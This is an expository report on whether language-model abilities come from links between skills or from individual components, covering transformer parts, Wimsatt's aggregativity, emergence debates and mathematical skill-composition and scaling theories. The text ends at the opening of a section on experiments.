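# Does intelligence in AI systems lie in the connections between skills or in individual components?

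## The claim, the parts it concerns and the ways to test it

A large language model is a computer program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to predict the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. This training gives the program abilities that its makers did not program by hand, such as translating, adding, tracing a pronoun back to its noun and finding a figure in a table. Researchers disagree about where these abilities are located. Some hold that an ability comes from interactions among many parts, and that no single part contains it. Others point to abilities that depend on a few identifiable parts. The same disagreement arises over larger systems that combine several models, or one model and a library of written instructions, to do a task.

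According to the relational view, a capability comes from the interaction of parts and cannot be credited to any one of them. According to the component view, it can be credited to an identifiable part or a small set of parts. Experiments can test whether a part should be credited with an ability by checking whether removing it destroys that ability while leaving most others intact, and whether it does the same job whenever it receives the right input. If a system plainly has an ability but no part passes both tests for it, that is evidence for the relational view.

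Both views can be correct about the same ability. Suppose an ability depends on twenty parts out of several thousand, and on the signals those twenty pass to one another in a fixed order. The component view fits because the twenty are a small, nameable set within the whole model, and the relational view fits because none of them does the job alone. Each description is correct for its own choice of what to count as one part. A claim of either kind therefore has to name the ability, the parts and the sort of link involved.

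Suppose, as a running example, that a user gives a language model a table of prices and asks what the item in row 5 will cost after a 20 per cent increase. The table lists the item at 80, so the right answer is 96. A skill is an ability that one can test on its own, and this task uses two: reading a price from a table and adding 20 per cent to a number. Composition, which means using the result of one skill in another, also requires the 80 to get from the first skill to the second.

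### The parts of a language model

Most current language models follow a design known as the transformer. The model first splits its text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers, often several thousand long. It then works through a stack of layers, commonly some dozens. Each layer takes in the list at every token position, computes something from it and adds the result back to the list. The running list is the residual stream. In a simplified form that leaves out some rescaling, the rule for a layer is:

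new stream = old stream + output of the attention heads + output of the neurons

After the last layer the model converts the list at the final position into a probability for every token that could come next.

Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head computes a kind of search pattern, compares it with a label computed at every earlier position, and converts the matches into weights that add up to one. It then uses these weights to blend information from those positions and bring it to the current one. In this way, a head could match the words "row 5" in the question to the right line of the table and carry information about the 80 forward to where the answer will appear. Neurons work on one position at a time. A neuron computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream, passes it through a simple non-linear function and writes the result back along a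 fixed direction. Some models replace the block of neurons in a layer with several parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a router that picks which experts process each token.

The weights are the numbers that determine what a head attends to, what it copies, and how strongly a neuron responds to each entry in the stream. Training sets the weights, and they stay fixed in ordinary use, while the activity of heads and neurons changes with every input. In this report, a component is a physical part at a stated scale, such as a neuron, a head, a layer or an expert. A connection is a route by which the output of one part or skill affects another.

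Two components of a transformer rarely have a dedicated connection between them. A head in layer 10 writes to the residual stream, and a neuron in layer 20 responds to a mixture of what that head and everything else wrote. The strength of their connection depends on how much the direction the head writes in overlaps with the direction the neuron responds to. To cut the connection, an experimenter has to block only that head's contribution to the neuron's input, which is harder than cutting a dedicated connection would be.

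### Two ideas from 1986

The relational view has two well-known ancestors, both from 1986, that are easy to confuse. Marvin Minsky, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published the first in *The Society of Mind*. In the book's *Prologue*, he sets out to build a mind from small processes called agents, each doing something so simple that it takes no thought. Intelligence appears when these agents join "in certain very special ways". His running example is a child's ability to build towers from blocks. An agent named Builder calls on others that find a block, get it and put it on the tower, and these call on others to see, grasp, move and release. A list of the agents is not enough to predict what Builder does, because one must also know which agents work for which. Builder seems from the outside to know how to build, although it consists only of switches that turn one another on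 and off.

The second idea belongs to connectionism, the school that models thought with networks of simple units. *The Appeal of Parallel Distributed Processing*, by McClelland, Rumelhart and Hinton, describes networks that store only the strengths of the connections between units. These strengths let a network recreate a pattern when something prompts it. The paper contrasts this with the usual models of memory, in which knowledge is a stored copy of a pattern and remembering means retrieving the copy.

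The chapter illustrates this with a small network. Four units represent the sight of an object and four represent its smell, each with an activity of +1 or −1, and sixteen connections run from the first group to the second. To link the sight of a rose to its smell, one sets each connection to the product of the activities of the two units it joins, divided by four, so every strength is +0.25 or −0.25. When the network receives the sight of the rose, each smell unit gets four contributions of magnitude 0.25, all with the correct sign, which add up to its correct value. If one sight unit is silent, each smell unit gets only three and reaches a magnitude of 0.75, still with the correct sign. To teach the network about steak as well, one calculates a second set of sixteen strengths and adds each to the corresponding strength in the first set. No connection then represents the rose alone, but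 each sight still calls up its own smell as long as the two sights are uncorrelated.

For McClelland and colleagues, a connection joins two units that may mean nothing by themselves, whereas Minsky's connections join agents that already have a job. In *Logical vs. Analogical or Symbolic vs. Connectionist or Neat vs. Scruffy* (1990), Minsky complained that connectionists tried to build learning systems with as little architecture as they could, and that such uniform, densely connected networks could hardly do more than one thing at a time. He attributed the mind's powers to thousands of specialised sub-systems and to arrangements that let each use the abilities of the others, so much of the credit goes to the parts and their variety. His complaint has proved a poor forecast, since a transformer repeats one layer design many times and handles parsing, which Minsky thought beyond weakly structured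 networks. Training may still produce specialised sub-systems within that uniform design, in which case he was right that intelligence depends on them but wrong that systems with so little built-in architecture could not develop them.

The distinction matters for evidence because a weight between neurons is not a link between skills. Adding 20 per cent presumably depends on a great many weights. Deleting one of them may not affect the link between reading the table and calculating the sum, and that link may itself depend on thousands of weights. The connectionist thesis is true of every transformer by construction, since whatever the model learned in training is in its weights. It therefore doesn't show whether the relational or the component view is right, because the weights used for percentages might all be in one layer or be scattered across the whole model. Finding out which requires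 studying the skills and components, not only the weights in which training stores them.

### Three readings that an experiment can separate

"The ability lies in the connections" can mean at least three things, and each calls for its own experiment.

(a) *The severed link.* Cutting the link destroys the ability but leaves both skills intact. Here the experimenter stops the 80 from reaching the percentage step. The model should still answer 80 when asked for the price in row 5, and 96 when asked for 80 plus 20 per cent, but it should fail when asked what the item in row 5 will cost after the increase. All three results are necessary, because a failure on either of the first two questions would mean that the cut had damaged a skill. A more informative test keeps the link and changes the information passed through it. The experimenter runs the model on a second table in which row 5 costs 50,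 records what the reading step passes on, and inserts that record into the run with the original table. If the answer changes from 96 to 60, the experimenter has located the link and learned what information it carries.

A model may use one mechanism to add 20 per cent to an 80 typed by the user and another to add 20 per cent to an 80 it has just worked out itself. If only the second mechanism is broken, "both skills survive" when tested separately, but the model could fail the combined test even though every link is intact. Good experiments on this reading have to rule that out.

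(b) *Joint information.* The parts together carry information about the outcome that neither carries alone. For example, suppose row 5 holds a price of either 80 or 120, and the instruction is either to add 20 per cent or to take it off, with all four cases equally likely. The results are 96 and 64 for the lower price, and 144 and 96 for the higher. Someone who knows only the price, or only the instruction, has an even chance of guessing correctly whether the result is 96, but someone who knows both can be certain. This kind of information is usually called synergy, and there are ways to estimate how much of it the parts of a network carry.

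Measuring joint information and cutting the link can give opposite results. If the instruction is always to add 20 per cent, the price alone determines the answer and there is no joint information, yet cutting the link still ruins the ability. If the price travels by two separate routes, the model may have plenty of joint information and lose nothing when an experimenter cuts one of them. A statistical measure describes what an observer could infer from the parts, but only an intervention can show whether the model uses that information.

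(c) *Rewiring.* Connecting the same parts differently changes what the system can do. Suppose the row number goes to the percentage step first. Five plus 20 per cent is six, so the reading step then returns the price in row 6, say 45. The two skills are unchanged, but the system now answers a different question. This test gives the most direct evidence that arrangement matters, because the parts stay constant by design. It is also the hardest to run on a trained network, whose components have adapted to signals from particular neighbours and may not work elsewhere. It is much easier to run on systems assembled from separate models or programs.

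The readings also differ in scope. Cutting a link shows whether one connection is necessary for one ability, while rewiring, where it works, is evidence about the whole range of abilities that the same parts can produce. Finding necessary connections for a few tasks therefore doesn't show that most of a model's abilities depend on how its skills connect.

### When a whole is only the sum of its parts

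All three readings draw on the old idea that a whole is more than the sum of its parts. The philosopher of biology William Wimsatt made this idea precise by first asking when a whole is nothing more than that sum. In *Aggregativity*, Wimsatt (1997) proposed that a property of a system is emergent when it is not an aggregate of this kind, and he held that an emergent property can still be explained through the system's parts. One of his examples is an electronic oscillator. An inductance, a capacitor and a resistor oscillate when connected in the right circuit. None of them oscillates alone, but engineers can calculate the frequency from the properties of the three.

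Wimsatt (2006), in *Aggregate, composed, and evolved systems*, set out four conditions. Each concerns one property of a system and one way of dividing the system into parts, and each demands that the property hold steady while someone tampers with those parts:

1. Intersubstitution: the property stays the same when parts change places, or when equivalent parts replace them.
2. Size scaling: adding or removing a part changes at most the amount of the property and leaves its kind alone.
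3. Decomposition and reaggregation: the property survives taking the system apart and grouping the parts anew.
4. Linearity: the parts neither help nor hinder one another in producing the property.

Wimsatt's clearest example is a chain of ideal amplifiers, each of which multiplies a signal by a fixed ratio. The total ratio is the product of the individual ratios, so it does not depend on the amplifiers' order or grouping, and adding another only makes it larger or smaller. Wimsatt considers the fourth condition met too, because the quantity of interest is the exponent, and exponents add. Successive price increases work the same way. A price of 80 comes to 105.6 whether it rises by 20 per cent and then by 10 per cent, or by 10 per cent and then by 20 per cent.

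The ability to answer 96 from the table, however, fails intersubstitution, because swapping the two steps changes the answer, as the detour through row 6 showed. Replacing the reading step with an equally accurate reader would make no difference. Size scaling holds only in part. Adding a second increase of 20 per cent gives 115.2, which is still a price, but removing the reading step leaves no price at all. Whether the third condition holds depends on where one divides the process. If the increase is treated as multiplying by 12 and then dividing by 10, the multiplication can be grouped with either the reading or the division without changing the answer, provided the order stays the same. But if the reading step is split into finding the row and finding the price column, neither piece returns a price by itself. Linearity fails because the amount the percentage step adds depends on the price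 it receives. It adds 16 to a price of 80 and 10 to a price of 50.

The number 96 is a product, so the order of its factors doesn't matter, but the system that produces it is still sensitive to order. Wimsatt makes the same point about computers, which are not mere aggregates even if they only do sums.

He also warns that systems often look more additive than they are, because people forget what they have been holding fixed. The amplifiers pass the test only when they are connected in a chain. In a network with parallel branches, most swaps change the total. Real amplifiers also distort very weak and very strong signals, so their order matters even in a chain. People can make the same mistake with the residual stream of a transformer. Its final state is the sum of the starting list and everything each component wrote, but those terms can't simply be used to divide the credit for an answer,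 because what a component in a late layer writes depends on what earlier ones wrote. The terms add up for one input with everything else held fixed, which doesn't show that the ability itself is a sum.

### Whether the relational view is trivially true

If failing Wimsatt's conditions is enough to make a capability relational, almost every property counts as relational. Of the examples in his table, only mass meets them all. The stability of a pile of rocks does not, and neither does volume, because salt and water take up less room mixed than apart. Wimsatt grants that critics may fairly call this "a very weak notion of emergence". The objection is serious for artificial intelligence, because a language model depends on the organisation of its parts, but so does a pocket calculator or a door lock. An advocate of the component view can accept this and keep their position, since everyone agrees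 that a circuit needs its wires connected to work.

However, the conditions can be met to different degrees, and the degree is worth knowing. Wimsatt suggests setting a tolerance for how much the property can change when someone rearranges the parts before the change is too large to ignore. In a model, this change can be measured as a loss of accuracy. If swapping or replacing parts lowers accuracy by one percentage point for one ability and sixty for another, the second depends on organisation much more than the first, even though neither is a pure sum.

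A table that Wimsatt adapts from the geneticist Richard Lewontin shows how large the range can be. The task is to predict how one gene will evolve in a system of ten genes, each with two variants. Without simplifying assumptions, this takes 524,799 independent equations. If eggs and sperm unite at random, the number drops to 1,023. If the variants of different genes also occur together only as often as expected by chance, it drops to ten, and if the genes' effects also simply add together, it drops to one. Each assumption removes a kind of interaction that we would otherwise have to track. The analogous question for a language model is how many interactions between its components we have to track to predict whether it will answer 96. A short list would favour the component view and a very long one the relational view, with many possible results in between.

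The answer may also depend on the size of the parts being compared. In one of Wimsatt's models of inheritance, exchanging equivalent chromosomes doesn't change the outcome, but exchanging single genes does. Similarly, a network's experts could be nearly interchangeable while its neurons are not, or the other way round. Wimsatt describes a resulting error in which researchers find a division into parts that makes a system look simple, then conclude that only those parts matter. An advocate of the relational view can make the opposite mistake by showing that no single neuron carries an ability and concluding that no identifiable part does, without having tested heads, layers or small groups.

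The kind of system studied also matters. Wimsatt, following the biologist Richard Levins, distinguishes composed systems from evolved ones. In a composed system, such as an engineer's circuit, one can describe each part fully in isolation, and the whole depends on how the parts connect. In an evolved system, the parts developed together and may be hard even to identify. A trained network is closer to an evolved system, since the same training run shaped all its heads and neurons to suit one another. An agent that loads skill files (written instructions for particular kinds of task) or calls on other models is closer to a composed system. Applying a result from one kind of system to the other requires further argument.

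### Connections need something to connect

A different objection accepts that organisation matters but denies that an ability could lie in it. A link from the table to the percentage step is useless without a step that reads tables, and removing that step loses the answer just as cutting the link does. If losing the ability after cutting the link shows that the ability "lies in" the link, then losing it after removing the reading step shows that it lies in that step. Both are necessary, so showing that either one is necessary cannot settle where the ability lies.

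This is correct, and it rules out the strongest form of the relational view, on which the parts hardly matter. It also makes no sense to ask what share of a single success belongs to the connections, just as it makes no sense to ask how much of the 96 is due to the 80 and how much to the 1.2. But we can ask why two systems differ. Suppose two models each read tables correctly 95 per cent of the time and add percentages correctly 95 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent and combining the skills adds no further errors, each should get the combined question right about 90 per cent of the time. If one gets 90 per cent and the other 40, the shortfall suggests a problem in how the second model combines the skills. If instead two models combine their skills equally well but one reads tables poorly, the difference lies in a component. The useful experiments therefore vary the connections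 while holding the skills constant, or the reverse.

Minsky would not have disputed the objection. In his account, understanding a large system means learning first how each part works, then how it interacts with its neighbours, and finally how those interactions produce what an observer sees from outside. Training adds a complication, because a model whose training text contains many price increases might learn the whole task as one skill, leaving no link to cut. Whether a given capability is relational may therefore change during training.

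### Capability and intelligence

The popular form of the claim is about intelligence, which Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, argue is separate from the capabilities discussed so far. They call a capability emergent only when success at a task comes with a new, coarser description inside the system, one that ignores most of the fine detail but still predicts what the system will do. Their model is fluid dynamics, which describes a fluid with a few bulk quantities instead of following each molecule. Emergent intelligence also requires the system to use such coarse descriptions internally across a wide range of problems, typically by carrying an idea from one field to another with little change. Their example is the inverse square law, which applies to gravity, electrostatics and acoustics.

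A pocket calculator illustrates the difference between capability and intelligence. It contains many efficient procedures and outperforms people at arithmetic, but it cannot draw analogies between procedures or adapt a rule to a new purpose. A gifted mathematician, they write, is more than a vast collection of calculators and is often rather poor at calculating. Their test of intelligence is whether a system can do more with fewer ideas. By that test, the price example shows only capability, since a look-up table wired to a calculator could complete the task.

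Krakauer and colleagues also use a stricter sense of emergence than Wimsatt, who asks only whether a property depends on how the parts fit together. They list five signs, at least some of which should be present: a new organisation that appears as the system grows, an abrupt change of phase, compressed internal representations that the system uses, a new internal "alphabet" for encoding regularities, and skill in one task that carries over to others. A system can depend entirely on its organisation and show none of these signs. They cite researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, who say that only an overwhelmingly large causal graph could faithfully capture the mechanisms of such a model. If that is right, it supports the relational view, because so many interactions matter, but it weakens the case for emergence in the stricter sense, because no short description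 has replaced those interactions.

Sudden jumps in performance, which much of the literature on language models treats as the mark of emergence, need the same care. In one example Krakauer and colleagues discuss, a model with six billion parameters (the adjustable numbers of a network, mostly weights) got 1 per cent of three-digit additions right, one with 13 billion got 8 per cent, and one with 175 billion got 80 per cent. Later work found that some such jumps become gradual improvements under a more finely graded score, though other studies cast doubt on how general that finding is. Even a real jump need not indicate emergence, because a program that works only once its last piece is in place will also improve abruptly. If a model could already read tables and add percentages, and the link between these skills formed late in training, its score on questions that require both might jump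 from zero to nearly perfect. That jump would be good evidence that the link matters, but on Krakauer and colleagues' account it would not be evidence for or against emergence.

The experiments that bear on the relational view measure capability, meaning whether a system performs a task and whether it still does so after a change to its parts, links or training. Many of them don't establish even emergent capability as Krakauer and colleagues define it, because that requires a new internal description, which a test score alone cannot reveal. Studies of a network's internals come closer, but their results are not always clear. Researchers trained a transformer only on legal moves in the board game Othello and found that it had formed an internal representation of the board. A later study described the same internals as a large bag of heuristics, and Krakauer and colleagues consider the evidence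 weak that the representation drives the choice of moves.

As of September 2025, the paper's position was that language models had not been shown to have intelligence. Rising test scores since then do not settle the matter, because the paper judges intelligence by economy and scores measure only successes. It gives particular weight to learning from instruction. Monkeys and people can both learn by trial and error which of two sets of symbol pairings is in force, and both form a characteristic pattern of activity in the hippocampus as they learn, but a person who hears the rule in words can form that pattern within minutes. The paper maintains that nobody has yet demonstrated anything similar in a language model. This is open to dispute, since such models readily follow written instructions, but experiments are needed to determine whether their internal representations reorganise when they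 do. Others may also reject the paper's definition of intelligence. If intelligence just means solving a wide range of problems, enough capability amounts to intelligence, and the distinction between the two matters much less.

In the price example, showing that the model stops answering 96 when a link is cut is a finding about capability. It would begin to bear on intelligence, in Krakauer and colleagues' sense, if the model also used the same internal representation of proportional change for a rent, a dose of medicine and the growth of a town, and if one sentence of explanation were enough to extend that representation to a case the model had never seen.

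## Mathematical models of how skills combine

A language model that can read a table and add a percentage must also be able to connect those two skills to work out the price of an item in the table. Large models have thousands of skills, and several research groups have used the mathematics of networks to work out how the ability to combine them should grow with training. They represent the skills as points in a graph, with lines between skills that occur together or work together. In this section, a "connection" means one of these lines, which need not correspond to a pathway inside the model.

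### Skills and the texts that need them

Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, use a bipartite graph, whose lines only connect points of one kind (skills) to points of another (pieces of text). A line joins a skill to a text if a reader needs that skill to understand the text. The theory assumes that every text requires the same number of skills, k, selected at random.

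The theory measures understanding with multiple-choice questions, called cloze questions, attached to each text. A classic example is "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence", followed by a question about who feared violence. Answering it requires resolving the pronoun, understanding cause, and knowing something about councils and demonstrations.

A model's competence on a skill is its success rate on the questions attached to texts that need that skill. Its competence on a group of two or more skills is its success rate on texts that need all of them. Suppose 1,000 texts need table reading and 50 of those also need percentages. A model that succeeds on 900 of the 1,000, including 40 of the 50, has 90 per cent competence on table reading and 80 per cent on the pair.

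Scaling laws connect this picture to real language models. These are formulas, fitted to many training runs, that predict how well a model of a given size will guess the next token. For DeepMind's Chinchilla models the formula is:

loss = 1.61 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the loss is the average penalty for poor guesses. The 1.61 reflects the unpredictability of language, which no model can remove. The other two terms add up to the excess loss, which falls by about half when N and D both grow tenfold. Arora and Goyal assume that mistakes on the cloze questions closely track the excess loss.

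A low average error could still hide total failure on some skills, if the mistakes all fell on texts that needed them. The random lines limit how far this can go, because every text that needs a weak skill also needs k − 1 others. Let θ be the share of texts on which the model makes a mistake. At least a share 1 − α of the skills then have mistakes on no more than βθ of their texts, provided that:

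H(θ) < kθ · D(αβ, α)

Here H(θ) = −θ log θ − (1 − θ) log(1 − θ) measures how many ways there are to choose the texts with mistakes, and D(q, α) = q log(q/α) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − α)) measures how unlikely it is that a share q of random lines would land on a share α of the skills. When the inequality holds, this unlikelihood outweighs the number of possible choices, so almost certainly no set of mistakes can be more concentrated on particular skills. For example, with eight skills per text and mistakes on 5 per cent of texts, at least 80 per cent of skills have mistakes on at most about 17 per cent of their texts.

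The result extends to pairs of skills if we join the texts in twos at random. Each double text needs 2k skills, or k pairs, and at most 10 per cent of the double texts contain a mistake. Pairs therefore behave as single skills would in a model with twice the error rate, and the error limit guaranteed for 80 per cent of them rises from 17 to about 31 per cent. If the model and its training data then grow tenfold, the model's error rate halves and pairs reach the level that single skills had before. Another tenfold increase does the same for groups of four. These guarantees set only a minimum for competence, which could grow faster in practice.

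### Combinations missing from the training text

A thousand skills form 499,500 pairs and about 41 billion groups of four. If a training set has ten million texts that each need eight skills, every text covers 28 pairs and 70 groups of four. Across the whole set, each pair appears about 560 times on average, but fewer than 2 per cent of the groups of four appear at all. A model competent on even a tenth of the groups of four must therefore be able to handle many that were absent from its training set.

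In a more extreme example from Arora and Goyal, a model trained on ten billion tokens is good at each of 10,000 skills. By the doubling rule, each tenfold increase in training tokens doubles the number of skills it can combine, so at ten trillion tokens it is good at most groups of eight. There are about 10^32 ordered ways to choose eight skills from 10,000, so almost none of them can occur in the training text. If the assumptions hold, a language model does more than repeat behaviour from its training text.

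However, the theory derives this conclusion from the scaling law and does not explain how a network succeeds on new combinations of skills. The law describes loss on text the model has not seen, and most such text contains new combinations, so a steady fall in that loss already implies success on them.

The definition of competence also doesn't require the skills to interact. For example, a text about a shop might come with one question about its price table and another about a percentage. A model that answers both counts as competent on the pair, even if it didn't need one answer to find the other. Arora and Goyal say their accounting avoids having to define what combining skills means. Competence on a single skill is also measured on texts that need k skills, so it is less surprising that competence on pairs follows closely behind.

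### When enough skills are linked

*An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus in Language Models* (Nayak and Varshney, 2024) adds links between the skills themselves. In their theory, a language model learns concepts from texts and uses them to build skills at several levels of difficulty. Two skills at the same level count as linked if enough different pairs of their concepts appear together in training texts and the model already has the simpler skills that both depend on.

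Nayak and Varshney then assume, without deriving it, that composition is transitive. If training has linked table reading to percentages, and percentages to loan interest, the model can also combine table reading with loan interest. Any two skills joined by a chain of links, however long, can work together.

Let c be the average number of links per skill, placed at random. While c is below 1, the skills form many small islands. Above 1, a single island, the giant connected component, takes up a fixed share g of all skills, however many there are. A skill lies outside it only if every skill it links to lies outside as well. With random links, that happens with probability exp(−cg), so:

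g = 1 − exp(−cg)

In this theory, a task that needs m skills is certain to succeed if all m are in the giant component. This happens with probability g^m, which is a lower bound on accuracy because skills within a smaller component can also combine.

| Average links per skill (c) | Share of skills in the giant component (g) | Lower bound for a task with 3 skills | Lower bound for a task with 6 skills |
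|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or less | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 0.31 | 0.03 | 0.001 |
| 1.5 | 0.58 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.89 |

If 1,000 skills have an average of four links each, there are 2,000 links, or 0.4 per cent of the possible pairs. Yet adding these links raises the bound for a three-skill task from zero to 94 per cent. The number of skills stays the same, so the whole gain comes from connections. This theory is the clearest expression of the relational view in this section.

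Much of that gain depends on transitivity. In a random graph with 1,000 skills and four links each, two skills are typically about five links apart. Under the theory, a model can combine them because a chain connects them through several other skills, even though the task never uses those others. If each link in a chain of five worked 90 per cent of the time, the chain would work 59 per cent of the time. The paper's accuracy curves use chosen values for the number of skills and the strictness of the linking rule, and the paper does not estimate c for any trained model.

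Accuracy rises more smoothly with model size on tasks that draw on skills at many levels, because each level passes its threshold at a different size. If the levels fall into separate clusters, accuracy rises, flattens and rises again. Nayak and Varshney conclude that a plateau may come before another improvement.

### Learning skills and linking them at the same time

A sudden improvement need not come from links between skills. *A Mathematical Theory for Learning Semantic Languages by Abstract Learners* (Liao, Chang and Hong, 2024) describes an idealised learner that can pick up a new skill from a text only if it already has every other skill the text needs. Each skill it learns makes more texts usable, and it can learn further skills from these. With an average of five skills per text, errors stay high until there are about 2.5 training texts for every skill, then drop sharply. In this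 theory, a learner understands a text as soon as it has all the necessary skills, without having to learn how to combine them.

The same paper also links any two learned skills that share a text and calculates when a giant component forms. With an average of one skill per text, the learner acquires skills gradually, and the giant component appears only at about 1.5 texts per skill. With five skills per text, the learner acquires the skills at the same time as the giant component forms. Either could then cause a sudden gain, and its timing would not be enough to tell which. The calculation assumes the learner acquires skills independently, and its results differ from the paper's simulations when texts need only one or two skills on average.

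*A Percolation Model of Emergence* (Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues, 2024) tested a related idea on a small transformer. Percolation theory describes when scattered links join into one large cluster. The researchers invented a language with 900 entities, such as people and objects, and 18,000 properties, divided among ten classes. They trained the transformer to write sentences in this language, unscramble sentences and build sentences around given words.

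The transformer learned the grammar in about 100 training steps. At around 1,000 steps it suddenly learned which subjects, verbs and objects go together, and its scores on the other two tasks jumped soon afterwards. At around 10,000 steps it began to learn which descriptions fit which entities. Lubana and colleagues estimate that the transformer could have scored 15 to 20 per cent on descriptions just by remembering pairs seen in training. It reached 30 to 35 per cent, so it must have inferred some pairs it had never seen.

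Their explanation uses chains of known entity-property pairs. For example, if men and lawyers both walk, and men can be stoic, then a lawyer can probably be stoic too. Such chains connect most of a class once the number of known pairs passes roughly the square root of (entities × properties), which here is about 4,000 pairs. If the transformer relies on these chains, quadrupling the number of properties should double the training needed before the third phase begins. The results fitted that prediction, but the same change delayed unscrambling about eightfold, and the paper has no explanation for this.

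The experiment shows that a transformer's ability to generalise can depend on how densely its training data are connected. But the links join words to properties, not skills to one another. The square-root rule is also not unique to chains. According to the paper, the threshold for statistically detecting separate classes follows the same rule, so the transformer may have sorted entities into classes without following chains.

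### Whether sudden jumps come from the scoring

Several of these theories are meant to explain sudden gains, but some researchers doubt that the gains are sudden. In the best-known objection, quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), Schaeffer and colleagues say that nonlinear or discontinuous scores "produce seemingly emergent abilities", while linear or continuous ones show smooth and predictable change.

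*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the simplest case. A hidden score rises steadily with the logarithm of model size, but the test records only whether that score exceeds a pass mark. The recorded result jumps from 0 to 1 although nothing inside the model changed abruptly. Tests that require an exact answer have a similar effect. If a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right 70 per cent of the time, independently of the other digits, it gets the whole answer right 17 per cent of the time. At 90 per cent per digit the figure is 59 per cent, and at 98 per cent it is 90 per cent.

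Some sudden jumps in performance remain when accuracy is replaced with a continuous score. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du and colleagues rescored models on the multiple-choice exams MMLU and C-Eval, using the probability given to the right option and a measure of squared error. Like accuracy, both scores began to improve only after the training loss fell below a threshold. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models trained on addition from different random starting points and tested them on longer numbers. The models fell into separate clusters even on a continuous score, so a pass mark alone cannot explain the clustering.

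A continuous score can also be a poor measure. Lubana and colleagues point out that averaging the error over digits gives 22 and 11 the same mark when the right answer is 21, although 22 is much closer. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) also questions the objectors' statistical test. Scores of 5, 10, 20 and 90 per cent from four models of increasing size would not count as emergent under that test, despite the final jump.

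*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt, simultaneous changes in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, and interprets them as signs of internal reorganisation. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness as contested. The evidence so far suggests that scoring creates some jumps but not others.

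The dispute matters less for skill graphs than it may seem. Arora and Goyal's theory predicts gradual improvement, which they call slow emergence. Nayak and Varshney accept that the choice of score affects what a test shows, but argue that the ability to combine skills has a real underlying threshold. Their argument follows from their assumptions and is not independent evidence. Even in their theory, the giant component grows continuously from zero, so a small increase in links just above the threshold brings only a small gain.

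### A rival theory with independent units

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) take close to a pure component view, explaining how networks improve without referring to links between skills. They propose that a network's knowledge consists of indivisible units called quanta, each of which retrieves a fact or carries out a procedure. A network either has a quantum or lacks it. In the simplest version of the theory, each prediction needs at most one quantum, and networks learn the most frequently used quanta first.

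The theory also assumes that the kth most useful quantum is needed with a frequency proportional to k^−(α+1). After a network has learned n quanta, the loss it could still remove comes from the ones it lacks, and their frequencies add up to a total proportional to n^−α. If α is 0.4, learning ten times as many quanta leaves about 40 per cent of the removable loss. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, this loss falls with model size by the same rule, which matches the general shape of real scaling laws.

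Michaud and colleagues tested this on an artificial task with 500 subtasks. In each subtask, the network had to determine whether three particular digits in a string of 100 zeros and ones included an odd number of ones. Networks learned individual subtasks abruptly and at different times, but the average loss fell smoothly. Overall performance can therefore improve smoothly while individual skills appear suddenly, even if the skills do not interact.

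Independent units can also reproduce the table for linked skills. If a model has each of three skills with an independent probability of 0.58, it has all three with a probability of 0.20. If the probability for each skill rises to 0.98, the probability of having all three rises to 0.94. A steep rise on tasks that need several skills is therefore not evidence that the skills are linked. If units are independent, a model that fails such a task must lack at least one of the skills, whereas Nayak and Varshney allow a model to have all three and still fail. Telling the two theories apart requires testing the skills separately as well as together, which experiments such as Skill-Mix make possible.

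Real language fits the simplest version of the theory poorly. Michaud and colleagues examined Pythia, a family of language models with 19 million to 6.4 billion non-embedding parameters. For most tokens, the loss improved at several model sizes, which suggests that several quanta contribute to one prediction. They also grouped tokens by how the smallest model's parameters would need to change to predict them better. The group sizes followed a power law with an exponent of −1.24, against a predicted −1.08, but the uncertainty is at least 0.2, so this is weak support for the theory. They compare quanta to Minsky's simple agents, although Minsky's account also depends on which agents work for which. They concede that a graph of dependencies might describe quanta better than a list of independent ones.

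*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quantization model accurately predicts how loss falls with model size but usually underestimates how fast it falls with training steps. The paper proposes an alternative, the domino model, in which skills tend to be learned one after another, but it does not claim that this model fully describes real scaling either.

In *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) keep the quanta but let them depend on one another. For example, computing x^8 is easier to learn once a network can square a number. In their theory, a network next learns the quantum with the highest ratio of demand to difficulty, where difficulty depends on what the network has already learned.

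They tested this on artificial tasks in which harder functions build on simpler ones. When the harder functions were only 1.1 times as common as the simpler ones in the training data, networks learned the simpler ones first. When they were five times as common, networks learned most of the harder functions first, apparently through direct shortcuts. Depending on its training data, a network can therefore build an ability from simpler skills or learn it as a single unit.

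### What the theories assume about skills

Most of these theories assume a set of skills without testing whether a trained network contains anything that corresponds to them. Arora and Goyal assume only that a list of skills exists and that texts draw on it at random, without specifying the list. This makes their theory general, but it also means a good fit to a scaling curve cannot confirm that the skills are real or that the network stores them separately. One person could divide the price task into two skills and another into five, which would change m and therefore Nayak and Varshney's bound.

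Minniti and colleagues tried to recover the units from a network instead. They trained a three-layer transformer on 300 numbers to turn digits into English words, so that 346 becomes "three hundred forty six". They extracted 13 candidate quanta from the record of its training, then built a substitute network in which these quanta pass messages to one another. The substitute has 35.7 per cent of the transformer's parameters and predicts the same next word 84.7 per cent of the time. Deleting the messages, or replacing them with others, substantially damaged its output.

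That result supports the relational view of the substitute, which needs the messages as well as the units. It is weaker evidence about the original transformer, because the researchers built the message channels into the substitute and cut them only there. They have not yet shown that the transformer uses the same channels, and have not applied the method to natural language or a large model.

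## Experiments on models that have the skills but must combine them

Testing a model's skills separately and then together can help decide whether the skills work as independent units or depend on connections between them. Only in the second case could a model have every skill a task needs and still fail. In this section, a connection is whatever lets a model use the result of one skill in another. The experiments record only a model's answers, so they don't show what the connection is inside the network.

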